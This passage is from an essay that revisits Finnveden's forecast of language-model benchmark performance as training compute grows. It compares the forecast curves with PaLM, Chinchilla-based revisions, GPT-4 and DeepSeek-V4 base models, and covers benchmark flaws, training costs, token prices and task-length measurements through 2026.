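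This matters for the forecast because so much of the projected compute goes into the last part of the curve. Finnveden had set the maximum about 5% above the human score. If the benchmark answers are unreliable in that range, a model could approach the maximum without understanding language much better, or fall short of it no matter how much it improved.

Michael suggested searching for questions that people agree on and the model gets wrong. Finnveden replied that this test would be too strict, because people and machines have different strengths, and by the time a model beats people at everything, it will be vastly better at most things. He pointed to chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but a person working with a computer could still do better than the computer alone. Anyone who waited for computers to be better in every situation would have concluded that they had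 surpassed people at least 20 years too late.

They also disagreed about what a few-shot score shows. Finnveden argued that a single model that does well on dozens of few-shot tests must be using methods that work on all of them, which are far more likely to work on new tasks. Michael agreed that these methods would be more general, but argued that a few examples cannot fully specify a task. People fill the gaps by working out what the other person wants, whereas GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text found on the web. He expected its answers in unusual cases to depend on incidental details of wording.

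Michael's strongest argument was about jobs. A journalist has to decide what is news, choose whom to call, judge which sources to trust and take responsibility for the result, and no benchmark covers any of that. Even customer service involves working through complicated company systems. To automate it, a company would have to put every action a representative can take, and every policy on when to take it, into a form a program can use. Michael asked why a web page wouldn't then work just as well.

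Finnveden thought many uses could tolerate mistakes. An error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be disastrous in a self-driving car, but someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong item at most about four times a year. He also guessed that a score of 90% on these deliberately difficult tests would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary interactions. Michael disagreed. He said that researchers choose benchmarks because they are convenient and leave room for progress, and that he had seen models with high scores on inference tests fail within five minutes of casual use.

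Finnveden largely conceded the broader point. He completely agreed with Michael that even a model with six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 would not do journalism, management, accounting, engineering, programming or education as competently as people. He also did not think anyone would automate a job by describing it to a powerful language model and giving ten examples, and he accepted that automating the simpler tasks on his own list would not amount to transformative AI. He was surprised that the internet had not made researchers more productive, and concluded that a time-saving tool has to be extremely good and very general to speed things up much.

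Finnveden still thought the scores were informative about the pace of progress. He would expect faster progress in AI if he learned that models would get near-maximum scores on dozens of benchmarks, with fewer than 100 examples of each, in 2022 rather than 2032.

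## How later models compare with the curves

In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, the first model large enough to test Finnveden's curves. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added its results to his graph within days, in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), and kept the curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 models.

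PaLM's average score was on the curve. Its scores were on trend for common sense and reading comprehension, above trend for SuperGLUE, and below trend for sentence completion, pronoun puzzles and question answering. PaLM improved a lot on ANLI, but no more than an S-curve would suggest. Finnveden found the match in the average amusing but gave it little weight, because the average counts the pronoun puzzles as much as SuperGLUE, which he considered a far more robust test.

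He also found a result on the trend a little disappointing. PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and its makers claimed to have improved their methods, so it should have beaten a curve fitted to 2020 models. But the comparison may understate PaLM's performance. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training text. He had placed GPT-3 by its measured loss, which was slightly worse than the scaling laws predicted. If PaLM's loss was also worse than predicted, its points belong further left, where the curves are lower, and its scores look better against the trend.

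### The Chinchilla revision

That same spring, DeepMind published new scaling laws along with a model called Chinchilla. The new formula for the loss was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the reducible loss. According to this formula, parameters and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter. To follow the 20-token ratio with the same compute, Google would have trained a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens.

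In the comments on Finnveden's PaLM post, a reader asked how much closer the forecast had moved and guessed two orders of magnitude. The reader then overlaid graphs from the Chinchilla paper, extended the lines by eye and concluded that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. The reader doubted this result because it put superhuman scores only about one order of magnitude away.

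Finnveden objected that the graphs compared Chinchilla with a version of the old laws in which the amount of text grows very slowly, a version he had not used for his largest models. He also objected that the two sets of losses were hard to compare, because OpenAI and DeepMind had measured loss on different text, divided into different tokens. Comparing GPT-3's measured loss of 1.73 directly with the Chinchilla formula's floor of 1.69 would wrongly suggest that almost no improvement was left. For a model with GPT-3's size and training text, the formula gives a loss of 2.00, of which 0.31 is reducible.

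By May 2023 Finnveden had worked out a conversion that moved the point where his average curve reaches 0.90 from about 10²⁸ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶, or from 32,000 times GPT-3's compute to 1,600 times. This 20-fold reduction (1.3 orders of magnitude) was smaller than the reader had guessed but larger than the tenfold reduction Finnveden had originally allowed for the combined effect of better software and scarcer text. At his 2020 prices, the cost fell from $42 billion to $2 billion.

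The same laws raised the compute in Cotra's neural-network estimate, because a brain-sized network now needed more data. When Finnveden reran her calculation, he increased the data for a trillion-parameter model from about 1.6 × 10¹¹ examples to 2.1 × 10¹³, a factor of 134. He also let data grow in proportion to parameters, whereas in the old version it grew as roughly the 0.8 power of parameters. For a network of 500 trillion parameters, this change multiplies the data by about another 3.5. The median compute estimate rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

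The two forecasts therefore moved almost four orders of magnitude apart and lost most of their earlier agreement about parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 2 trillion parameters. Under the old formula, 10²⁸ FLOP corresponded to about 66 trillion. The middle of Cotra's 80% interval, on a logarithmic scale, is around 550 trillion, which is about 8 times the old figure and 270 times the new one. Two trillion is still inside her very wide interval.

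### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden's 2023 update also added two new models. Google had not disclosed the size of PaLM-2, but in a passage of the technical report quoted by Willison (2023), it described the largest version as significantly smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute. A leak to CNBC gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM-2 is a weak test of the curves because Finnveden had to rely on this leak to place it. Google also attributed part of the improvement to careful data selection and a more efficient design, which his horizontal axis does not measure.

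OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the relevant benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the trend on ARC, a set of school science questions. It matched the trend on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. It scored below the trend on WinoGrande and on DROP, which asks questions about a passage, often requiring some arithmetic.

The two largest GPT-3 models give a rough idea of the shortfall on WinoGrande. Under the Chinchilla formula, their reducible losses are 0.40 and 0.31, and their normalised scores were 0.41 and 0.57. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that used this much compute in the recommended way would have a reducible loss of about 0.14, and a sigmoid through the two GPT-3 points predicts a score of 0.90. GPT-4 answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, a normalised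 score of 0.77. With losses from the original Kaplan formula, the same two points predict about 0.73, so GPT-4 scored slightly above the 2020 forecast and well below the revised one. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but they suggest that the Chinchilla revision may have made the forecast too optimistic for at least some tests.

### Base models in 2026

Finnveden's forecast was about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had further training as assistants. The Chinese company DeepSeek still publishes its base models' scores on several of the old benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models, Flash and Pro. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

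The table gives raw scores, with normalised scores in brackets. The normalised scores use a maximum of 99% for WinoGrande, as in Finnveden's scheme, and 100% for the other tests. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | DROP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 77.7 (0.57) | 79.3 (0.72) | 36.5 (0.37) | 71.2 (0.71) |
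| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 79.5 (0.60) | 85.7 (0.81) | 88.6 (0.89) | 82.8 (0.83) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 81.5 (0.64) | 88.0 (0.84) | 88.7 (0.89) | 85.6 (0.86) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 87.5 (0.77) | 95.3 (0.94) | 80.9 (0.81) | not published |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, which gave its models no worked examples on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 70.2% on WinoGrande, 7.5 points lower than with them. If examples helped V4-Pro as much, it would score 89%, or 0.80 on the normalized scale. The two-point sigmoid predicts 0.88 for V4-Pro's compute with the Chinchilla losses and 0.71 with the Kaplan losses.

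Finnveden said he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute were enough for near-maximum scores, and that part of his forecast has held up. V4-Pro was trained with 31 times GPT-3's compute and GPT-4 with 67 times. GPT-4 came close to the maximum on HellaSwag and ARC, but neither model did so on every benchmark, even with several years of better methods.

The revised mark of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to check. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about that much compute. But xAI reported Grok 4's results on newer and harder tests, and part of the compute went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Its predecessor, Grok 3, may be closer to what Finnveden had in mind. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although xAI's claim that it used ten times the compute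 of Grok 2 implies only about 3 × 10²⁶. Without few-shot scores for either model, nobody can tell whether average performance reaches 0.90 where his curve predicts.

### Bad questions, leaked answers and longer training

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to a range of leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 250 DROP questions, they removed 41 as badly written and corrected the answers to 6 more. These flaws accounted for 77% of the errors that models made on the sample. This may explain why the three DeepSeek base models in the company's comparison score within half a point of one another on DROP, although one uses nearly four times as many parameters per token as another. If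 these models are already close to the highest attainable score, normalising against a maximum of 100% makes their scores too low.

The team found only 5 bad questions among 200 from the Winograd Schema Challenge, the older test of pronoun puzzles on which WinoGrande is modelled, and these caused just 10% of the errors. In one of the sound questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Several leading models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. WinoGrande's much larger set of questions may contain more mistakes, but the results on the older test suggest that much of the shortfall on WinoGrande is real.

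These benchmarks had been online for years when DeepSeek gathered its training text, so its models may have seen some of the questions and answers. Leaked answers would raise scores, so they can't explain why WinoGrande scores lag. Leaks are a more plausible concern for DROP, where V4-Flash used eight times GPT-3's compute and scored 52 points higher.

Developers have also moved away from the Chinchilla recipe. V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens for every parameter it uses at a time, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run. *Think Twice* (2026) compares a set of small open base models, most of them with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They score between 61% and 71% on WinoGrande, so the best roughly match GPT-3's score without worked examples. This is close to what the Chinchilla formula predicts, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have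 a reducible loss of 0.27, a little better than GPT-3's 0.31. It also fits Finnveden's assumption that models with the same loss get similar scores, however they reached it. But by the formula, the reducible loss of an 8-billion-parameter model would stay above 0.17 even with unlimited text, while a model at the 5 × 10²⁶ mark would be at about 0.09.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger departure from the forecast. OpenAI's o1 was trained this way to reason at length before answering. When Vendrow and colleagues tested it without worked examples, it got all 209 of the cleaned-up DROP questions and 190 of the 195 pronoun puzzles right. Finnveden's curves describe models that answer straight away, so this result doesn't test them, but it does show that developers found another way to reach near-maximum scores on at least some of his tests.

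### What training cost

At Finnveden's 2020 price, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $2.1 billion. Dror Poleg, whose chart in *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database, says the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. If that range covers Grok 4, a dollar bought between 2 and 20 times as much computation as Finnveden had assumed. He had expected a tenfold improvement to take five to ten years, and Grok 4 came out in July 2025, less than five years after his post.

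AI companies now have budgets of $1–10 billion or more, but they don't spend them on one final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. Much of this pays for experiments. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which comes after the model learns to predict text and includes reinforcement learning. Companies also need chips to run their models for customers. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

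Larger runs are becoming easier, however. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so the site could reach Finnveden's original 10²⁸ mark in just over two months.

Training text has not run out either. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 30 times what Finnveden estimated for Common Crawl, and he had been confident only of getting ten times as much.

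### The price of a word

Finnveden expected a model with near-maximum performance to cost less than one cent a word. xAI launched Grok 4 at $15 per million output tokens, or about 0.002 cents a word, which is less than half of GPT-3's price and several hundred times below his upper bound. Users also pay for the reasoning Grok 4 writes before it answers, but even with 50 tokens of reasoning for each word of the answer, the price would be under 0.1 cents a word.

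Finnveden was too pessimistic about this mainly because he assumed that models would grow to trillions of parameters and use all of them for every token. V4-Pro uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did. Hardware and software also improved. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

### Office tasks and longer projects

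Many of the tasks on Finnveden's list, such as copy-editing, summarising papers and writing routine code, are now ordinary uses of AI. He sensibly called his compute figure a shaky upper bound for automating them; people were using models for such work well before any training run reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Whole jobs are harder for models than benchmark tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two best on its general index of AI capabilities. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees. This fits Finnveden and Julian Michael's view that a model can do very well on tests and still fall short of a competent professional.

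Finnveden had also warned that the benchmarks give little evidence about long-term planning. The evaluation organisation METR measures something closer to it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Its measure is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. (This differs from Cotra's horizon length.) On mostly software tasks, the figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set, and METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Progress on the old benchmarks has been much slower. On WinoGrande, for example, V4-Pro beats DeepSeek's previous base model by 2.6 points.
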